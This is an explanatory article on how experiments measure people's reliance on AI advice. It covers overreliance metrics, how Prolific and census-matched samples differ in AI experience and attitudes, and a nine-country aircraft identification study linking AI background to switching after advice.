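# How participants' AI literacy, prior attitudes and culture affect measured reliance on AI

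## How reliance is measured and how the choice of participants enters the result

Reliance on AI advice means following a recommendation from an AI system. Doctors who screen for breast cancer and banks that decide on loans already receive such recommendations, and some are wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. People rely appropriately when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and management run experiments to measure how close people come to appropriate reliance.

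*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested lay people or crowd workers. The average study had about 309 participants. Researchers usually recruit them through an online panel, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose members have signed up to take paid studies. Panel members tend to know more about AI and use it more than the general public does. Readers of the results usually want to know about a different group, called the target population, such as hospital staff, job applicants or the general public.

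In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat reliance as an action and trust as an attitude, and note that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Questionnaires capture reliance only partly, so counting what people did is safer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was .425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in how often people followed the advice unexplained.

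### A typical experiment

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) used a design shared by many other studies. Each participant saw ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people and estimated how many people were in each. The participant then saw advice and gave a second estimate. In the first of the three experiments, half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and the other half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 other people. The most accurate fifth of participants earned a bonus.

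Unless participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether they took the advice or already thought the same. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included this first answer.

To observe overreliance, researchers also need some wrong advice. In their first two experiments, Bogert and colleagues gave only correct numbers, so nobody could overrely. In the third, they doubled the correct number on half of the questions. Other researchers use a real system's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, then picked the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Either way, the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, and that rate may not match the error rate of any product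 in use.

### Switch rate and weight of advice

The switch rate is the share of trials on which a person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Some studies, such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), count only changes to the AI's answer. The denominator also varies. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure in their main text as a share of all decisions, but in their appendix as a share of the decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. If there are 100 trials, 40 initial disagreements and 20 switches, the rate is 20% under the first definition and 50% under the second. People who initially agree with the AI more often have fewer chances to switch, so the second definition is fairer for comparing groups of different skill.

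For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 out of a possible 40, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so Bogert and colleagues drop those trials. They also take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which matters when a person moves away from the advice. With the same advice of 140, going from 100 to 80 scores +0.5 in their version and −0.5 without absolute values. A mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everybody moves halfway to the advice, or from one in which half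 the people adopt it and half ignore it.

The same measure is also used to compare sources of advice. Algorithm appreciation means following the same advice more when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. Algorithm aversion means following an algorithm less than a human source that is no better. Bogert and colleagues found appreciation in their first experiment, where identical advice received a weight about 0.11 higher under the algorithm label. This is not evidence of overreliance, because all the advice was correct and moving toward it improved people's answers. A group can show both appreciation and underreliance, for instance if it gives correct advice a weight of 0.4 when it comes from an algorithm and 0.3 when it comes from a crowd. In the third experiment, where half of the advice was wrong, bad advice lowered the weight more for the algorithm (by more than 0.14) than for the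 crowd (by about 0.11).

### Why right and wrong advice need separate figures

A single acceptance rate counts both accepting right advice, which is desirable, and accepting wrong advice, which is not. Each of the invented groups below sees 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Invented group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct final answers |
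|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% | 80 |
| Follows three times in four, whatever the advice | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% | 65 |
| Discerning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 75% | 89 |

The group that follows everything scores high in both of the first two columns, while the discerning group scores high in only one. The last two groups have the same overall acceptance rate, but one overrelies five times as often as the other.

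In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared four displays. With the plainest, which gave only the AI's overall verdict, participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time. With the fullest, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and the car's specifications, each with an explanation, they followed right advice 77.4% of the time and wrong advice 64.6%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Correct decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was right three times in four and agreeing with it more often improved accuracy on average. The evidence for an effect on wrong advice is weaker than for right advice. The difference across the four displays could be due to chance (p = .218), but when the researchers pooled the displays, participants overrode wrong advice less often with separate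 verdicts than without them (35.8% against 41.9%, p = .040).

Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter definition of overreliance, which counts a case only if the person first answered correctly, received wrong advice and then followed it. Their measure of relative self-reliance is the share of trials with a correct first answer and wrong advice on which the person keeps that answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials with a wrong first answer and correct advice on which the person takes the advice. Both measures exclude trials on which the AI confirms the first answer, because there is no way to tell what the advice contributed.

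The definition of overreliance can create or remove a difference between two groups of participants. Suppose two groups each see 100 pieces of wrong advice in a yes-or-no task. Before seeing the advice, the skilled group has 80 right answers and the unskilled group has 50. Both groups switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, and nobody changes an answer that matches the advice. The strict definition counts only these switches, as a share of disagreements, so both groups overrely at 30%. The loose definition counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, so the skilled group scores 44% (20 wrong from the start plus 24 switches) and the unskilled group 65% (50 plus 15). The drawback of the strict definition is that it uses fewer trials, especially for the least skilled participants. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach.

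### How the makeup of a sample enters the average

People differ a good deal in how much they rely on AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with 121 Prolific participants in which overreliance in one condition averaged 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.8 points. Each person made only twelve scored decisions, so chance accounts for part of that spread. The rest reflects differences between participants, so the average depends on who took part.

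Divide a sample into groups. Write s for a group's share of the sample and r for the rate at which its members follow wrong advice. The sample average R is then the sum, over all groups g, of share times rate:

R = Σ s_g × r_g

Suppose that frequent users of AI follow wrong advice 30% of the time and infrequent users 60% of the time. A panel with 80% frequent users would follow wrong advice 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36% of the time, while a public with 40% frequent users would follow it 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48% of the time. The panel's figure is too low only because its mix of users differs from the public's. If the two rates were swapped, the panel's figure would be too high, at 54% compared with 42% for the public. If the rates were equal, the mix would make no difference. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate in each group, because knowing that panel members use AI more isn't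 enough to determine whether the panel's figure is too high or too low.

Researchers can recompute the average using each group's share of the target population (reweighting), but only if the sample contains enough people from each group. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used a Mechanical Turk sample in which 191 people gave their background, and only 14 of them reported a high-school education or less. Those 14 people account for 7% of the unweighted average. If reliance varies with education, reweighting would require an estimate of their group's rate, and each person would account for 7% of that estimate.

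### AI literacy, prior attitudes and country

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI is, how it works and where it fails. Researchers either test it or ask people to rate themselves. Self-rating is quicker, and Raees and Papangelis note that studies mostly measure users' skill with AI this way. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, asked 289 participants how much they knew about AI. Of these, 40 said they knew nothing, 205 said they knew basic concepts, 43 said they had used AI algorithms and one claimed to be an expert. About seven in ten gave the same answer, which fits both someone who has read about AI in a newspaper and someone who has taken a course on it. Self-ratings also reflect confidence, which may affect reliance independently of knowledge. A finding about self-rated literacy may therefore not hold for tested literacy.

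Prior attitudes are a person's expectations of AI, trust in it and feelings about it before the experiment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list disposition to trust and expertise in the task among the influences on baseline reliance. Researchers have to ask about attitudes before the first trial because the trials change people. In the crowd-counting study, participants who received algorithmic advice became more confident in their own first guesses as the trials went on.

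Country is a rough stand-in for culture, because countries also differ in income, schooling, language, experience with AI and the kind of person who joins a study panel. Any of these could produce a gap in reliance. Many studies don't compare countries. Mishra and colleagues recruited only German speakers living in Germany or Austria, and Buçinca and colleagues only adults in the United States.

### Predictors and moderators

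A participant characteristic can predict how much people rely on AI, or it can change how much an intervention affects their reliance. Suppose a training course lowers overreliance from 60% to 50% among people with low AI literacy and from 40% to 30% among people with high AI literacy. Literacy predicts overreliance, but the course reduces it by ten percentage points in both groups. If the course instead lowered overreliance from 40% to 15% in the high-literacy group, literacy would also change the effect of the course. Literacy is strictly a moderator only in the second case, but researchers often call it one in both.

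In a statistical model, a moderator appears as an interaction, a term that lets the effect of one variable depend on another. Mishra and colleagues included such terms for the display and the explanations. They entered familiarity with AI only as a control, so their model estimates whether familiar people decide correctly more often, but not whether the display affects them differently. Moderation is also harder to detect than an overall effect. With 240 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a display effect of 3.7 points across the whole sample, but within half the sample the effect had to be 5.9 points for the same chance. A difference between the halves would have to be larger still. A study of this size that reports no moderation may have had too few participants to detect it.

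This distinction determines which findings carry over from a panel to the public. Bogert and colleagues concede that their participants may have been more comfortable with technology than most people, and so more inclined to follow an algorithm. They still expect the shift toward algorithmic advice on hard questions to be universal. This treats comfort with technology only as a predictor, an assumption they did not test. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), however, note in *Does More Advice Help?* that AI literacy interventions have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. Where this is true, the average benefit of an intervention depends on the makeup of the sample, just as the average level of reliance does. It is the average of the effects in each group, weighted by the group's share of the sample.

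## One survey of AI attitudes run on Prolific and on a census-matched panel

A panel distorts an estimate of reliance only if its members differ from the target population in something that affects reliance. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) looks for such differences by comparing two samples of US adults who answered the same questionnaire in November and December 2024. The researchers work at the Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about AI, especially AI that might be sentient. One sample had 1,510 people from Prolific. The other, which the researchers call the Ipsos sample, had 1,099 people from Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other survey panels, chosen to match the US census.

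On Prolific, the survey used the "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. A quota caps a group's share of the sample, so once enough people under 35 have joined, no more can. The Ipsos sample also matched the census on region, education and income.

| | Census | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 29% | 28% | 32% |
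| Aged 55 or over | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| Female | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 32% | 39% | 51% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with AI | – | 48% | 16% |
| Works with AI | – | 19% | 31% |
| Owns an AI or robotic device | – | 29% | 43% |

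(The published census shares for education add up to only 78%, so the table scales them up to 100%.)

The Prolific sample came within three points of the census on age and sex. It did not match the census on education and income, for which Prolific sets no quotas. Its members were more likely than the public to have a degree, and they had much lower incomes. About 11 people, or 0.7% of the sample, had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious.

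The samples also differed widely in experience with AI. More than twice as many Prolific members as Ipsos members had talked to a robot or AI, and only a third as many had none of the listed experiences, which also included reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with friends or family. The samples differed less in how often people interact with AI. Prolific members averaged 1.58 and Ipsos members 1.22, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The question asked about devices that "can choose their own behavior", so some regular chatbot users may not have counted chatbots.

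### AI use in the general population

Surveys of the public suggest that the Ipsos sample was closer to the truth. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of US adults used chatbots in the summer of 2024. That is close to the 29% of the Ipsos sample who had talked to a robot or AI a few months later, and about half of Prolific's 64%. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain a 30-point gap.

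Use has grown quickly since. By February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center used chatbots, and 24% used them every day. NORC (2026), a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that the share of people using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who had never used it fell from about half to 38%.

Several polls measure AI use in the past week instead. An Epoch AI poll that Ipsos (2026) released in April found 50%. The polling company SSRS (2026) found 52% in February, and its *AI Usage in America* (2026) found 65% in May. The May survey had 1,030 respondents and a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise from February.

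These figures also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents and word their questions. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from late 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 people (60% before weighting) had used an AI service in the past week. That is ten points higher than in the Ipsos poll the following spring, even though use was rising in between. For the October wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos used a probability-based panel, which invites people from a sample of home addresses instead of letting anyone sign up. Epoch AI also changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and warned that wording changes may affect how much use people report.

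Researchers therefore need to compare an experiment's participants with the public in the year the experiment was run. A sample in which 64% had talked to an AI was far above the public's share in 2024, but would be less unusual in 2026.

### Why age quotas don't fix familiarity with AI

Survey panels vary in age, so youth may not always explain the gap in experience. It is a common explanation because young people use more technology. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that early Mechanical Turk samples had very few older adults. But Pew Research Center compared ten survey samples in 2016, most of them from online volunteers, and found that people aged 65 or over were often overrepresented. People with a high-school education or less made up 21% of the average sample, about half their share of the population.

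Age can't explain much of the difference between the two samples in the Sentience Institute's comparison, because their age distributions were nearly the same. The tables in Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) also support this. In 2025, 58% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had ever used ChatGPT, as had 41% of those aged 30 to 49, 25% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of those 65 and over. Even a sample made up entirely of people under 30 would have fallen short of the 64% found on Prolific a year earlier.

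The older people on Prolific were probably unusual for their age as well. If a quarter of the members aged 55 or over had talked to an AI, which is Pew's 2025 rate for ChatGPT among people aged 50 to 64, then 86% of the younger members would have had to do so to reach 64% overall. A quota can ensure that a sample includes enough people over 55, but they will still be people who have joined an online platform for paid studies.

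Without quotas, age does add to the gap in chatbot use between Prolific samples and the public. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and analyzed the answers of 815. Of these, 61.3% were between 18 and 39, and 88.7% had used a chatbot. Pew's 2026 figures, reported in Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, put chatbot use at 66% among people aged 18 to 29, 61% among those aged 30 to 49, 42% among those aged 50 to 64 and 23% among those 65 and over. Applying these rates to the ages in Hou and colleagues' sample gives about 58%. The sample's younger age would therefore explain about nine points of its difference from the public's 49%, leaving about 30 points unexplained.

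Part of the remainder comes from wording, since Pew asked whether people use chatbots and Hou and colleagues asked whether they had ever used them. Wording also mattered within Hou and colleagues' survey. Asked about their experience with chatbots and language models, 22.8% of participants answered "no experience", but only 11.3% left chatbots unticked on the list of systems they had ever used.

Using chatbots doesn't make someone technically skilled. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken a course on AI, and 77% of the remaining participants had never programmed, but familiarity was still high. Participants on Prolific choose which studies to take, and this one was called "Views of AI", so people interested in AI may have been more likely to pick it.

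Researchers often judge a panel by its demographics. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from 12,933 Prolific participants between May 2023 and August 2024, and concluded that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent. They called the sample nationally representative because its gender, ethnicity, education and age distributions were within half a percentage point of the population's every month. That match doesn't show whether participants had used AI as much as other Americans or felt the same about it. In its 2016 comparison, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education did not strongly predict its accuracy.

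### Differences in attitudes

Answers from the Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items after each sample was weighted to the census. These differences were not necessarily large, because with samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question is statistically significant. Pauketat and colleagues highlight, among other differences, a larger gap in support for a ban on developing sentient AI, which was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the Ipsos sample.

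Prolific members also perceived less threat from AI and felt less moral concern for it, and both differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. Prolific members scored 0.30 points lower on the index of perceived threat (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44).

Youth is a poor explanation for this result too. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves, even though they use it the most. If the Prolific sample had resembled young Americans, it should have perceived more threat than the Ipsos sample.

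The survey measured attitudes and gave participants no advice to accept or reject, so it does not show whether these differences would increase or reduce reliance. Prolific members see little danger in AI, which may make them follow it more readily. But they have also used it a lot and may have seen it make more mistakes, which could make them more careful.

### Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts

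If Prolific members differ in education, politics and experience with AI, those characteristics might account for their different attitudes. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the difference between two groups' averages into a part that measured characteristics explain and a part that they don't. It takes four steps:

1. In each sample, fit a regression that estimates how much the attitude changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. These estimates are the slopes.
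2. For each characteristic, subtract the Prolific average from the Ipsos average.
3. Multiply that difference by the characteristic's slope, averaged over the two samples. The result is the characteristic's contribution to the gap.
4. Add up the contributions to get the explained part. Whatever remains of the gap is the unexplained part.

As a formula, with x̄ for a characteristic's average, b for its slope and k for each characteristic in turn:

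Ipsos mean − Prolific mean = Σ (x̄_Ipsos,k − x̄_Prolific,k) × b_k + unexplained part

Ipsos members averaged 1.43 on exposure to AI through news, films, books and similar material, and Prolific members averaged 1.90, a difference of −0.47. The reported contribution of exposure to the 0.43-point gap in moral concern was −9.1%, or about −0.04 points. Dividing −0.04 by −0.47 gives a slope of about 0.08, so people with more exposure felt slightly more concern. The contribution is negative because, based on exposure alone, the Prolific sample should have scored higher than the Ipsos sample, but it scored lower.

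The table gives the results for all six indexes. The last column is the gap multiplied by its unexplained share, which is the gap expected if the two samples had the same measured characteristics.

| Index | Ipsos mean | Prolific mean | Gap | Share explained | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI has a mind | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −44% | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.41 |
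| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −120% | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 7.6% | 0.29 |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −111% | 0.48 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −40% | 0.35 |

The measured characteristics explained 4.3% of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples in moral concern and 7.6% of the gap in caution. For the other four indexes, adjusting for these characteristics would have widened the gap. Based on its members' characteristics, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample on belief that AI has a mind, but it scored 5 points lower.

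Two measures of familiarity with AI had opposite effects on perceived threat. People with more exposure to AI through media perceived less threat, and this exposure contributed 39.4% of the gap. People with more direct experiences with AI perceived more threat, and these experiences contributed −60%. The list of experiences included seeing somebody abuse a robot, so it may partly capture bad impressions. A single question about familiarity would have mixed these two relationships.

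Pauketat and colleagues conclude that they could not have matched the Ipsos results by screening Prolific for people with little exposure to AI or by controlling for exposure. Reweighting on the characteristics they measured would fail for the same reason. They suggest that unmeasured factors and complex interactions between factors may explain the remaining difference between the samples. That remainder also includes any difference in how strongly a characteristic affects attitudes in each sample, so it need not come from one hidden trait of Prolific members.

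### How well the Ipsos sample represents the public

The Ipsos sample also consisted of people who had joined online panels, so matching them to the census on six characteristics doesn't make them a random sample of Americans. Langer (2026) quoted guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that researchers should avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared several kinds of survey and found that samples from volunteer panels were the least accurate, even after weighting by demographics. If people who rarely go online are missing from both samples, the real gap between Prolific and the public could be larger than the study found.

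Some of the unexplained gap could also come from careless answers rather than different attitudes, if members of the Ipsos sample were less attentive. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which covers 13,053 people, found that samples built on demographic quotas matched the population more closely, but their members answered less attentively, largely because more of them used phones.

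Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 Mechanical Turk users whether AI systems and robots should have each of eleven rights. They repeated the study with 164 people whom the survey company Qualtrics had selected to match US demographics, and found similar views. However, a sample of 164 has a margin of error of nearly eight points on a yes-or-no question, so the study could have missed a difference as large as the one Pauketat and colleagues found on banning sentient AI. The study also predates ChatGPT, so few people in either group could have used a modern chatbot.

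GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) used a stronger benchmark. GESIS, a German social science institute, recruited 1,768 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and another 800 through ALLBUS, a national survey that selects participants at random. In late 2023 it asked both groups about ChatGPT and AI. For each response option, it divided the difference between the two groups' shares by the share in the random sample, then averaged the results. An option chosen by 10% of the social media group and 5% of the random sample would count as a 100% difference.

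On this measure the groups differed by 37% in their use of ChatGPT and by 15% in their attitudes to AI. The 37% is an average across five response options. The share of regular ChatGPT users was twice as high among people recruited through advertisements, while the other four options differed by only about 21% on average. An experiment that recruited this way would have had roughly twice the share of regular users found in the German public, even though its participants' attitudes to AI were fairly typical.

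## Aircraft identification with AI advice in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how AI background affects reliance on AI advice among 9,016 adults in nine countries. They concluded that people with the least background are slightly averse to algorithms, that people with a little background overrely on them, and that overreliance levels off among people with the most. If so, a panel whose members have more AI background than the public could overstate or understate the public's reliance, depending on how much background each group has.

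The researchers study international security and wanted to know how armed forces might use AI. The detailed figures come from their 2023 preprint, and the same conclusions appear in the abstract of the published article.

### The task

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had three clues: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten scored rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, and some pictures hid one clue completely.

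After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm". The researchers told participants that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right, which made eight advice conditions in total. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

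Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong. If each kind came up equally often, the extensively tested AI and the AI still in testing were both right half the time, which is no better than guessing in a task with two possible answers. Participants did only slightly better, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds (53%).

Horowitz and Kahn's main measure is the switch rate, which was 23% across all trials with advice. Participants could not change their answers in the rounds without advice, so there is no way to tell how many of these switches they would have made without it.

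The description of the AI made little difference. Participants switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. Skill at the task mattered more. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched on more than 25% of trials with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

### The AI background index

The AI background index combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

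AI background = 1/5 × knowledge + 2/5 × familiarity + 2/5 × experience

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with military cadets and printed the questions behind the index. The knowledge score comes from two quiz questions, one on which of several statements about AI are true and one on the types of AI (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning). Answers to the familiarity question range from never having heard of AI to having extensive experience in AI research or development. The experience score covers programming and the use of nine kinds of product, including translation apps, voice assistants and search engines. It also depends on whether people think these products use AI, so someone who uses a translation app every day without knowing that it contains AI gets less credit than someone who knows.

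Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight because the quiz was hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants (0.28%) answered both questions fully correctly. The average index score was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.86.

People with quite different backgrounds can get the same score. Someone with the maximum on either familiarity or experience, and zero on the other two components, scores 0.4.

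### Switch rates at different levels of AI background

To estimate how the switch rate changes with AI background, Horowitz and Kahn fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to only the trials with AI advice. They included the index and its square, which allows the fitted line to bend. They also controlled for difficulty, practice score, age, gender, education, political ideology, attitudes to AI, country and the description of the AI. They repeated the analysis with each component in place of the full index.

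| Measure | Predicted switch rate at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four lines rise and then fall. This supports the theory, as does the fact that the researchers predicted a curve and registered their experiment in advance. But the people most familiar with AI still switched more than the least familiar, whereas the most knowledgeable switched less than the least knowledgeable. The rate for the highest knowledge score is based on at most 25 people, the number who answered both questions correctly.

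### Where the curve turns

The preprint gives the model's coefficients, so it is possible to calculate where the peak lies. The index enters the model as

1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

where B is a person's AI background. The result is in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. The expression is largest when B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. That is roughly 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Three quarters of participants scored below 0.313, so at least that many were on the rising part of the curve.

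The table uses the coefficients to calculate the switch rate at other scores, starting from the reported 20% at zero.

| AI background | Position in the sample | Calculated switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.23 | Average | 23.7% |
| 0.313 | Higher than three quarters of participants | 24.3% |
| 0.42 | Turning point | 24.6% |
| 0.86 | Highest score anyone reached | 19.4% |
| 1 | Highest possible score | 16.2% |

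The reported 16% therefore applies to a score that no participant had. At the highest observed score, the rate is about 19%, almost the same as at zero. (The preprint's text gives the maximum as 0.90 instead of 0.86, which also yields about 19%.) For most participants, the rate in the model rises slowly, by around four points between no background and the third quartile.

The evidence for the fall is also weaker than the evidence for the rise. At a score of 0.86, the slope of the curve is 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 × 0.86, or −1.37. The standard errors of the two coefficients are 0.483 and 0.653. The standard error of the slope depends on how the two estimates are correlated, but it can't be smaller than 0.64. The slope is therefore at most 2.1 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, and probably closer to zero than that.

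The unadjusted averages suggest a lower turning point, with switching peaking at around 0.2, near the mean and median of the index, and lower beyond 0.313. A model with a squared term fits only a symmetrical curve, so it may put the peak in the wrong place. If the true peak is at 0.2, about half the participants were past it, and a panel with more AI background than the public could rely on AI less than the public does. If the peak is at 0.42, the same panel would probably rely on AI slightly more.

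The model uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 trials with AI advice because many participants had no score for political ideology or attitudes to AI. The attitude questions allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and people who don't know what they think of AI probably have less AI background than others. Consistent with this, attitude scores were missing for 14% of the public sample but only 6% of the cadets, who had more AI background. People at the low end of the curve, who the theory predicts will be averse to algorithms, may therefore be underrepresented.

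AI background and the other variables together also predict very little about who switches. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.007, where 0 means it predicts no better than assigning everyone the average switching rate.

### The Dunning–Kruger explanation

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve with a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who have learned a little think they understand it and expect too much from it, and those who have learned a lot know where it fails.

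Testing this explanation would require comparing how much people think they know about AI with how much they actually know. The experiment included a quiz but did not ask participants to estimate their scores. The practice rounds gave participants an idea of how well they recognized aircraft, not of how well they understood AI.

The same curves for human advice would also help show whether the pattern is specific to AI. People with a moderate AI background may change their minds more often whoever advises them. Without that comparison, the lower rate of switching among people with the least AI background isn't proof of algorithm aversion either.

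Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI doesn't prevent overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that AI-literate people overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This finding is about confidence in one's own results, so it doesn't contradict the switch rates, but it makes the proposed reason for the fall less certain.

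The explanation has already influenced policy advice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that a little familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident in it, and they recommend qualification standards for users. If the curve described the effect of learning, a short introduction to AI could make complete beginners rely on it more. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and taught nobody about AI, so their results don't show whether such a course would have this effect.

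### Attitudes to AI

Horowitz and Kahn's second hypothesis was that people who trust AI more would switch more often after AI advice. They measured trust with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Most participants were fairly positive, with 73% agreeing that AI has many beneficial applications and 46% saying it was more accurate than humans on balance. But 43% considered it dangerous.

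The researchers conclude that the results support the hypothesis. In the unadjusted averages, people with the lowest trust switched least, although the rate did not rise steadily with trust. Trust also moderated the effect of how the AI was described. Participants with above-median trust were substantially more likely to switch if the AI was described as extensively tested, while this made little difference to those with below-median trust.

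The regression table seems to show the opposite. The coefficient for "normalized AI sentiment" is negative in all four models: −0.349 with familiarity, −0.203 with knowledge, −0.223 with experience and −0.274 with the full index. If higher values mean more favorable views, people who liked AI switched less when the other variables were held constant. With the full index, moving from the least to the most favorable attitude would lower a switch rate of 25% to about 20%. Only the coefficient in the familiarity model is significant at the 5% level.

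The trust score is higher for more trusting answers, but the table doesn't show whether the sentiment variable runs in the same direction. If the researchers reversed it, so that higher values mean more negative views, the coefficients would agree with their conclusion. They could also have found both results without reversing it, because trust and AI background are positively correlated, and the unadjusted difference between trusting and distrusting people may partly reflect their different backgrounds.

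The experiment therefore leaves the direction of the relationship unclear. *Bias in the Loop* provides a clearer result for wrong AI advice. People who favored automation accepted it more often, and skeptics detected errors more reliably.

### Country and year

The nine countries were Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn chose them partly for their investment in AI, and Stanford University's 2021 AI Index ranked all except Russia among the top 20 countries. They also wanted different regions and political systems, but included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In China and Russia they sampled only city residents, who may use more technology than rural residents.

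The regression model has a separate baseline switch rate for each country but a single curve relating switching to AI background for all nine. A general difference between countries such as Japan and Sweden therefore can't be mistaken for an effect of AI background. But the model doesn't show whether the curve holds within each country. Switching could rise with AI background in some countries and fall in others, and the pooled data could still produce an arch-shaped curve. The regression table also omits the country baselines, so it doesn't show where people switched most.

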